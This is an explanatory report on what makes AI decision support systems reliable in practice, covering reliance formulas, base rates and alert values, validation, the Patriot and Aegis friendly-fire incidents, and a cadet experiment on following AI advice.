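# Reliability of AI decision support systems across institutions, operators and contexts of use

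## What makes a decision support system reliable in use

A decision support system is software that gives its operator advice, an alert, a score or ranked options, and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a hospital program that warns a nurse about a deteriorating patient, a tool that gives a judge a risk score, and a radar display that labels an approaching aircraft as hostile. Some of these systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand, while others use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from past cases. Operators work for institutions that have their own rules about what the output is for.

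Someone who asks whether a decision support system is reliable may want any of three numbers. The first is the accuracy of the system's advice, which a developer can measure on stored cases without an operator. The second is reliability in use, which is how often people make the right decision with the system, for stated operators, rules and setting. The third is the benefit, which is the difference between reliability in use and how often the same people would be right without the system.

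The accuracy of an AI system alone, of people using its advice, and of people alone can differ widely. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites a judgement task in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people with its advice 69%, and people on their own 55%. The system therefore raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for an institution that has to leave the decision to a person, but keeping a person in the decision lowered it by four points for an institution that could have automated it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for a pairing that does better than the human alone and reserves "synergy" for one that beats both the human and the machine.

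Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. They found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy); they did worse. Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026) report the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear. Pairing helped more where people alone outperformed the AI, and often hurt where the AI was better. Because results varied considerably, the average can't predict what will happen in a particular hospital or headquarters.

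### Doctrine, operators and setting

A system's reliability in use depends partly on doctrine, the institution's standing rules on when and in what mode its staff use the system, who decides, and how. Civil institutions usually call this protocol. The UK Post Office provides an example, although its accounting system involved no AI. The system was faulty, and 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement based on its records. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) puts much of the blame on a belief that the system could not be wrong, which made it easier for those who relied on it to accept that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. A rule requiring an independent check of the books before any charge would probably have meant far fewer victims, even with the same faulty software.

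Operators differ in skill, training and confidence. Drivers often learn what a car's assistance features can do from written notes that come with an over-the-air update, without taking an exam. Inside knowledge of a system does not necessarily keep an operator attentive. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016, and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Autopilot goes beyond decision support because it steers the car, but its driver must still watch it and overrule it when necessary, as operators of advisory systems must.

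The setting of use includes the cases, data, equipment, workload and time pressure that the system meets in practice. A smoke alarm that stays quiet for years in a bedroom will go off every week above a toaster, and the household will eventually take the battery out. An advantage on easy work can also shrink when the work gets harder. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chat interface to a language model, and set them three tasks of rising complexity. The chat interface lowered mental workload overall and sped up the easier tasks, but both gains shrank as the tasks got harder, so a trial with only easy tasks would have overstated them. Neither interface was consistently better on accuracy.

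Kahn and colleagues divide the causes differently, into user, technical design and organisation, with time pressure and workload as a further layer. Design matters a great deal when a buyer compares two products, but it does not change when one product moves between institutions, so a difference in results must have another cause.

### A formula for reliability in use

Every decision follows either right advice or wrong advice, so three quantities are enough to compute reliability in use, R. Let q be the chance that the advice is right, a the chance that the operator decides rightly when it is right, and b the chance that the operator decides rightly when it is wrong. Then:

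R = qa + (1 − q)b

In a hypothetical hospital, the system's advice is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9). Staff decide correctly in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong (b = 0.4), so R, the share of all cases they decide correctly, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. A second hospital installs the same software. Its patients are different, so q falls to 0.8, and its staff have less time to check the advice, so b falls to 0.2. Without the system, staff at either hospital would decide correctly in 85% of cases.

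| Case | q | a | b | R | Against 0.85 unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | +4.5 points |
| New hospital | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −5 points |
| New hospital, after training in spotting errors | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | +3 points |
| New hospital, after training that only adds suspicion | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −29 points |

The system helps in the original hospital but does harm in the new one, even though four-fifths of its advice there is still right. The fall in q alone would have reduced R to 0.84, and the fall in b lowers it by another four points. Training that raises b to 0.6 makes the system useful again. It also produces the only case of synergy in the table, since the resulting R of 0.88 is higher than the accuracy of either the unaided staff or the advice alone. In the original hospital, R is half a point below the accuracy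 of the advice.

The last row is included because "train people to question the machine" could mean teaching them to override advice more often or to judge better when to override it. In a choice between two options, overriding right advice always produces an error and overriding wrong advice always corrects one. If operators override more often without getting better at choosing when, a falls by exactly as much as b rises, and they make more errors overall because right advice is more common. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. It splits the shortfall in performance, relative to a rational decision-maker facing the same task, into a loss from following advice too often or too seldom and a loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

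Automation bias, which lowers b, is following a system's advice when the advice is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues call the failure to act an error of omission and the mistaken action an error of commission. US Army crews made errors of commission when they fired Patriot missiles at friendly aircraft in 2003. Algorithm aversion, which lowers a, is rejecting a system's advice when the advice is right. Much of the experimental literature, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance instead.

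A low b does not prove automation bias, however, because the operator might have got the case wrong without the advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that people and models may draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If they do, they will tend to fail on the same cases even when the person does not defer to the model. To distinguish shared error from deference, a researcher has to record the person's judgement before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the system's wrong one. When the person's first judgement already matches the advice, the final decision cannot show whether they relied on the system.

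Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured a and b in an experiment with 240 participants, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that q was exactly 75%. For participants who saw only the overall verdict, a was 67.8% and b was 43.8%, which gives an R of 61.8%. Others also saw the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each verdict. For them, a was 77.4%, b was 35.4% and R was 66.9%.

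The richer display mostly made people agree with the advice more often, though the last figure alone would suggest that it had improved their judgement. The sum of a and b, which would be 1 for people who could not tell right advice from wrong, rose only from 1.12 to 1.13. R rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. At the same values of a and b, the richer display would lower R wherever the advice was right less than about 47% of the time. The evidence for the fall in b is weaker than for the rise in a. Across all four versions of the display that the researchers tried, the differences on wrong advice were within the range of chance, though a pooled comparison of displays with and without the separate verdicts showed a drop. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting every recommendation.

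An institution also cannot calculate R from its logs of how often staff accept the advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which the advice is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. All their decisions are right if they override only the wrong recommendations, but only a third are right if they override only correct ones.

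The formula treats a and b as fixed, but both can shift with q. Operators who rarely meet an error stop looking for one. If an upgrade in the original hospital raised q from 0.90 to 0.95 and the staff responded by no longer checking, b would fall to zero and R would rise by less than one point, instead of the nearly three that the old b would have given. Frequent errors can also lower a, as with the smoke alarm. It is therefore unsafe to combine a and b measured in one place with q measured in another. R also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as one error each, though hardly any institution would consider them equally serious.

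### Alerts, thresholds and base rates

Sensitivity and specificity measure missed cases and false alarms separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the system raises an alert, and specificity is the share of all other cases in which it does not. Most systems compute a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, because a lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

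A nurse with an alert on the screen needs to know something else, namely how likely this alert is to be correct. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is really present:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The system raises 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 69%. In a general clinic, only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease. There the system raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and its PPV is 16%.

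The accuracy of the advice, q, is 90% in both clinics. A program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate in the general clinic, but useless. A developer could report the same accuracy for both clinics in good faith, even though more than five in six alerts in the general clinic would be false. This is a persistent problem for hospital alerts that look for something uncommon, such as warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Few people calculate in their heads how a condition's rarity affects the share of false alerts. Psychologists call this failure base rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* treats it as a human bias that can combine with the system's biases.

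Developers of medical models often report first the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every alert threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison takes one patient of each kind, the AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is. A specialist clinic and a general clinic that differed only in how common the condition was would report the same AUROC. The measure also summarises all possible thresholds, including many that no hospital would choose, whereas staff work with only one. AUROC is a fair test of whether a model ranks patients well, but it does not show how likely a given alert is to be correct.

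### What a validation covers

If the worth of an alert can fall from 69% to 16% without a change to the software, it is unclear what an earlier test of "the system" established. Medicine has a similar problem with drugs. Kimmelman and London (2015), in *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, argue that drug development produces more than drugs, contrary to the common view. "Drugs alone are not therapeutic agents", they write, and are likely to be toxic without knowledge of how to apply them. Trials validate, and the label of an approved drug records, the substance together with its dose, its schedule, the population likely to benefit and any other treatment or monitoring it needs. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, had earlier called this package an "intervention ensemble".

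Researchers putting an ensemble together look for the values at which the drug works best and the boundaries beyond which it stops being useful. The boundaries matter because conditions in practice are not always ideal. If a drug protects the brain best three hours after a stroke, but nobody has established how late it still helps, a doctor whose patient arrives late has no evidence for deciding whether to give it.

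Kimmelman also describes a case in which developers drew a boundary in the wrong place. Before cetuximab was licensed in 2004, its colorectal cancer trials enrolled only patients whose tumours carried the protein that the drug attacks. Some medical centres later gave it to other patients, and a review of the outcomes found that response to the drug was unrelated to the protein. Evidence is missing for populations outside the tested range, but the treatment may still work well for them.

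In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi, London and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medical AI. They cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials were not shown to be better than standard care. They argue that evaluation should cover the tool and the practices around it: a defined use, how outputs feed into decisions, benchmarks for success, results for different groups of patients, stated limits, and monitoring after installation.

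Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, extend this to machine learning in general. Their "learning ensemble" is a set of components, each with boundaries, that together give reasons to believe a system is reliable. They distinguish ensemble-reliability, a system's disposition to produce adequate outputs consistently in its original context, from use-reliability, the same disposition in a new context. Evidence from the original context applies to a new one only to the extent that the new context falls within those boundaries. Despite its name, use-reliability is closer to q in a new setting than to reliability in use, R, because it is a property of the outputs, while R also depends on the operators' a and b.

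A system may work only for users with certain expertise, on hardware comparable to the developers', or on data that resemble the training data. Ratti and Zuchowski cite models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had learned differences between datasets, probably in how patients were positioned, instead of signs of the disease. Such models can appear to perform very well on images from the original sources but fail on images from elsewhere.

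Other components concern how developers measured performance and why they chose that measure. Ratti and Zuchowski favour sensitivity and specificity for diagnosis, because it matters to classify both sick and healthy people correctly. For finding mentions of a disease in patient records, they prefer precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), because most entries contain no mention and these measures leave out true negatives. The general clinic's 98 false alerts suggest that developers of a diagnostic system for a rare disease should report its precision too. A hospital should also know whether the developers chose to tolerate more false positives or more false negatives, since it may prefer the opposite.

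Ratti and Zuchowski provide grounds for confidence rather than a number, and they give no rule for how far a new context may differ from the old one before the evidence no longer applies. They discuss operators mainly as a reason to avoid certain contexts. They say little about how the same operators might do better or worse under different rules, which is where a and b have to be measured.

The reliability of a decision support system depends on what its output is used for. One well-known model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, which was correct in its data because hospitals treated such patients aggressively. The same prediction would be dangerously misleading for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, because triage depends on the risk a patient would face without that treatment. Ratti and Zuchowski make a similar distinction between a system that informs a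 clinician's management of a patient and one that drives it. Evidence that a system is reliable when it informs decisions is no reason to assume that it will be reliable when it drives them, even in the same ward with the same staff. An institution can therefore start using a system in a way that was never tested just by rewriting its protocol.

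## Patriot and Aegis under Army and Navy doctrine

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, and Aegis does a similar job from US Navy ships. Each uses radar to track objects in the air and a computer to work out what they probably are, and each can launch a missile at a threat without human approval. Kahn and colleagues chose the two systems to study how institutions contribute to automation bias, because the Army and the Navy have run very similar equipment under different rules for decades. Crews of both systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

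In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) traces the resemblance between Patriot and Aegis to the late 1960s, when the Pentagon studied whether one development programme could serve both the Army and the Navy. It decided that complete commonality was impractical, and the two designs were developed separately.

### From manual identification to automatic firing

Both computers identify a track, an object the radar is following, by comparing features such as its speed and location with stored criteria. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the system sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since its equipment may have failed or the system may lack the right codes.

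Kahn and colleagues match the modes of the two systems as follows:

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Separate programmed rules for IFF queries, for identification and for removing false tracks |
| The computer picks out threats, and the operator decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" (SM is the Standard Missile) |
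| The computer fires at tracks that meet set criteria, unless the operator stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

A Patriot crew sets the identification and engagement modes separately. Patriot is a decision support system when engagement is semi-automatic, but when engagement is automatic, the operator can only veto it.

The Navy calls the programmed rules in Aegis "doctrine statements", although they are software settings, not standing rules for the crew. Each is an if-then statement about characteristics of a track, such as its position, movement and IFF reply. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, says a ship's crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats before a deployment and writes the statements to fit them. The crew should rewrite them when the ship moves to another region.

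Neither system used machine learning in 1988 or 2003. Their computers applied criteria that people had written. Montgomery nevertheless counts both as "narrow AI", under a definition that covers any non-biological means of reaching a complex goal.

The case still bears on AI because the operator's task is much the same whether people wrote the criteria or a model learned them. The operator sees a label on a screen, has little means of checking how the computer arrived at it, and must decide quickly whether to act. Newer military software that uses machine learning, such as the Maven Smart System, also depends on people making that judgement well. After an accident, investigators can establish which written criteria an aircraft met, but a learned pattern would be harder to reconstruct, so the older systems are if anything easier to assess.

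### What each service told its crews

Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues quote, made automatic engagement Patriot's default. It explained that the crew has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a tactical ballistic missile, a rocket-powered weapon with a fairly short range. Training followed the same logic, and John Hawley and Anna Mares of the Army Research Laboratory criticised it for drilling crews by rote when they needed practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it more. According to Montgomery, the Army also gave the job to fairly junior people with limited experience because the mission was narrow and well defined.

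The Navy involved more people than the Army did in the steps between detecting a target and firing on it. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track for an Aegis engagement, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Montgomery adds that the Navy expects a ship's commanding officer to decide whether to fire. A keyed switch physically disables the launchers until someone turns it.

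Navy training material also taught crews to doubt their equipment. A 1991 manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed in 2019 still did not trust the system to run with a person only supervising it, partly because they found it hard to follow how the doctrine statements interacted. They also knew that weather and coastlines can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss real ones.

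However, the same passage of the manual instructs the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. A Patriot crew made much the same assumption about a British jet in 2003.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members instantly. (Some accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in Greenwich time.) The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into what went wrong.

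The Tornado's encrypted IFF passed a ground crew check before the engines started. Investigators later found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. They thought its power supply had probably failed in a way the cockpit display might not have shown. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. Coalition aircraft also carried an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry thought the poor connection to headquarters might have made the codes harder to obtain.

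As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Those criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, which the rules of engagement allowed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, but little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm.

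The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, including Patriot firing doctrine and training, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the Tornado's faulty IFF and the route the aircraft had to fly. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile. No one was hurt. By then some other pilots flying over Iraq distrusted Patriot, and Montgomery quotes one who was glad afterwards that there was one fewer radar to target them.

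About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the system had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks", when they followed the same aircraft. The system recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

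Accounts differ on how much Patriot did without its operators. Montgomery writes that Army crews generally let Patriot sense, plan and act without human input in 2003. The British inquiry, however, describes a crew who considered the Tornado for up to a minute and then launched. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and that a person confirmed the wrong identification. The more detailed evidence suggests that operators had a decision to make and followed the system's identification.

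If so, taking the system out of automatic mode would not have been enough to save either aircraft, because the Army already had a person in place who could refuse the system's advice. But its training and procedures left b, the chance of catching wrong advice, very low. Hawley later argued that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

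Patriot did well at the job the Army had prepared it for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed its performance in Iraq and found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight certain successes and one probable success.

The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. In 30 days, nine missiles arrived, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

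Those two numbers, combined with assumed alarm rates, show what share of missile alarms would be real. If the system catches every missile and each friendly sortie has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the war produces nine real alarms and 41 false ones, so 9 out of 50, or 18%, are real. The alarm rates in the table are illustrative because the board's public summary gives no measured ones, and the 900 missiles in the last row represent a hypothetical heavier war.

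| Missiles | Chance of a false alarm per sortie | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 96% |

Crews who trust every alarm would be right 96% of the time in the heavier war but usually wrong in the war they actually had, even with the same software and false-alarm rate. They would not be able to tell from the screen which kind of war they were in.

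Patriot's actual record was better than the first row of the table. Its batteries fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82% of the targets were missiles. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%, but in one of the three the F-16 fired, not the Patriot. The batteries wrongly fired on aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000, an error rate that would look excellent in a laboratory.

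False alarms were probably more common than firings, though. Montgomery quotes a reporter who spent time with a Patriot unit and described operators seeing missiles on their screens that did not exist or were really US aircraft. Error rates may also be better measured per sighting than per sortie. With 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even an error rate of one in a million sightings would have produced a few false alarms.

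The figures look worse for anti-radiation missile alerts, the kind that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado. All nine attacks were by ballistic missiles, and the board's summary mentions none by anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at these batteries, every such alert was false, however good the software was.

A crew may be right to fire even when the base rate is low. In the 18% case, assuming every shot hits, firing at every alarm makes sense only if letting a missile through is more than about four and a half times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The coalition feared chemical warheads, which could have killed far more people than a Tornado carries, so a commander might reasonably have accepted that trade-off. But the choice should be made in doctrine, before a war, because a crew with one minute to decide and no training in false alarms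 can't be expected to weigh it.

### Iran Air 655

The worst Aegis accident happened 15 years earlier, on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board, although the system's data were correct.

The United States was formally neutral in the Iran-Iraq War, and its warships were in the Gulf to protect merchant shipping. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark, a year before. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. On the morning of the accident, Vincennes was inside Iranian waters, exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats.

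Iran Air flight 655 took off late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. It climbed steadily within its assigned commercial corridor, and its transponder sent a civilian code. The radar on Vincennes detected it at once, but sailors in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks what is around the ship, attributed a military code to it. The crew called the aircraft on distress channels and got no reply. They then classified it as a hostile F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who was also directing the gun battle, fired two missiles.

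Investigators later found that Aegis had recorded the correct code and a continuous climb. According to Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, the captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat. Fogarty thought the captain had very little time to check what a team he trusted was telling him.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, which was 18 nautical miles away and had an older radar, correctly identified the aircraft as a commercial flight. The ship's captain, David Carlson, later said that the ships received worst-case intelligence warnings every day while airliners kept flying as usual. He thought anyone who read only the warnings could become paranoid about threats that did not exist. Carlson was describing a neglected base rate, and the error in this case was in people's expectations rather than in an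 alarm.

The Vincennes crew seem to have misread or misreported the Aegis data, so the correct information never reached the captain. Kahn and colleagues present the case as one in which bias against automation caused harm, but this is only partly convincing, because there is little sign that anyone saw that the aircraft was climbing and decided not to believe it. Disbelieving correct data and misreading it both lower a, but they need different remedies, because telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped a sailor who was looking at the wrong number.

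There are several explanations for the crew's mistake. The Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Ding reports a more mechanical possibility, based on Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction of the sequence. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, which USS Sides had entered, and then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Sailors who asked about 4474 would have got a correct report of the Navy aircraft's descent instead of information about the airliner. A third explanation is that the crew mistook the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

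If Dotterway is right, "the system worked" is true only in the narrow sense that each track's data were accurate. The display still let people attach those data to the wrong aircraft without warning them.

### How far doctrine explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour people's. The comparison is weaker evidence of doctrine's effects than it looks, although the accidents fit their conclusion. The Patriot crews followed the system's incorrect labels, and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data from Aegis.

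The missions differed as much as the rules. Patriot batteries in Iraq defended ground sites against a limited set of threats in an open war. Aegis ships face threats from every direction, often in places that are neither at peace nor at war, where firing by mistake could start a conflict. Each service may have chosen rules to suit its mission. If so, the mission could have shaped both the rules and the kind of accident, and a service that adopted the other's rules might still not have the other's kind of accident.

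There are also only three accidents to compare, two Patriot shootdowns and one by Aegis, in different wars. Nobody has counted how often crews of either system met an ambiguous track and rightly held fire, so there is no way to calculate an accident rate for each service. Experiments, including one with military cadets, can control such differences far better than a comparison of wars. The Navy manual that teaches distrust of IFF appeared three years after Vincennes, so it cannot show what that crew had learned, and the Navy may have written it with the accident in mind.

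Accident records also don't show the risks of caution. Montgomery argues that the Navy's insistence on human approval could be fatal against supersonic missiles, and imagines a destroyer whose crew has less than five seconds to respond. The scenario is fictional, but the time pressure is real, and a rule can be too slow even if no ship has been lost because of it.

The best evidence for the effect of doctrine comes from within the Tornado case. The board of inquiry thought a Patriot crew that waited would probably have seen the label change, even with the same software and the same failed transponder. The Army had chosen to teach crews to engage early. The board belonged to the service that had lost the aircraft, which might be a reason for caution, but it also blamed the Tornado's own equipment and the instructions to its aircrew.

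### Ding's rival account

Ding thinks the Pentagon's way of buying software had made operators likely to fail years earlier, so an explanation that starts with crews and their rules starts too late. Contractors followed the "waterfall" model, in which developers set the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators gave feedback mainly at the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive.

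Ding's account of Aegis relies partly on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with an earlier system. In the 1970s he pressed for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. Sailors in combat therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy's review of the software specification consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

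Tests did not expose the problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of a test threat in advance. It published its report three weeks after the Vincennes accident but had done the interviews before the accident, so the criticism did not come from hindsight.

Ding makes a similar case about Patriot. Operational tests had already shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet no one fixed the fault or told operators about it in training. He also recalls an earlier failure in 1991, when a Patriot battery missed an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had grown while the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because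 they doubted that crews would leave the system running that long.

The Dhahran failure is strong evidence for Ding, because a more vigilant crew would not have corrected the clock. Doctrine may explain more of the 2003 shootdowns than he allows. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. For the Tornado, that seems inconsistent with the inquiry's view that a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. Failing to warn operators about a known fault is as much a training decision as a software one. Hawley and Mares, whom Ding cites in support, attribute the problems partly to earlier decisions by trainers and unit commanders.

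As evidence that the alternative works, Ding cites flight-planning software that the US Air Force's own developers built with constant feedback from users. When the software was overloaded during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, they fixed it within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a planning error has different consequences from a missile launch.

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Poor acquisition can explain why the label was wrong or the display confusing in either service, but it explains less well why one crew fired within a minute when another might have waited. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and said this would require new software and displays as well as new training, so it did not choose between the two accounts.

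According to Brookings, Army rules now allow Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire, but crews typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The system had labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the manual-mode rule would not have protected either aircraft unless the software could distinguish aircraft from missiles.

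## Cadets, radiologists and endoscopists with different training

An experiment can give everyone the same task and advice, unlike a comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as the public did, but it is much harder to show that their training was the reason.

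### The aircraft identification experiment

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the first five, participants could still work out the answer from the picture. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so they could not always check the advice against the picture.

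In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the recommendation as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. A computer randomly set whether the advice was right or wrong, and participants received no advice in about one round in nine.

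The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

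The two sets of percentages for wrong advice have different denominators. The lower pair, 3.9% and 9.0%, seems to count every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Each person had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the expected totals are 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the actual totals. Including the rounds with right advice understates the risk by about half, because nobody could follow wrong advice in them. The higher pair comes from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. An institution that wants to know what its operators will do when the system fails needs the higher pair.

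If about half the advice was right, the figures in the last row mean that both groups kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with right advice. Many of those first answers must have been right already, so keeping them was not necessarily stubborn. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this outcome "algorithm aversion", but acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

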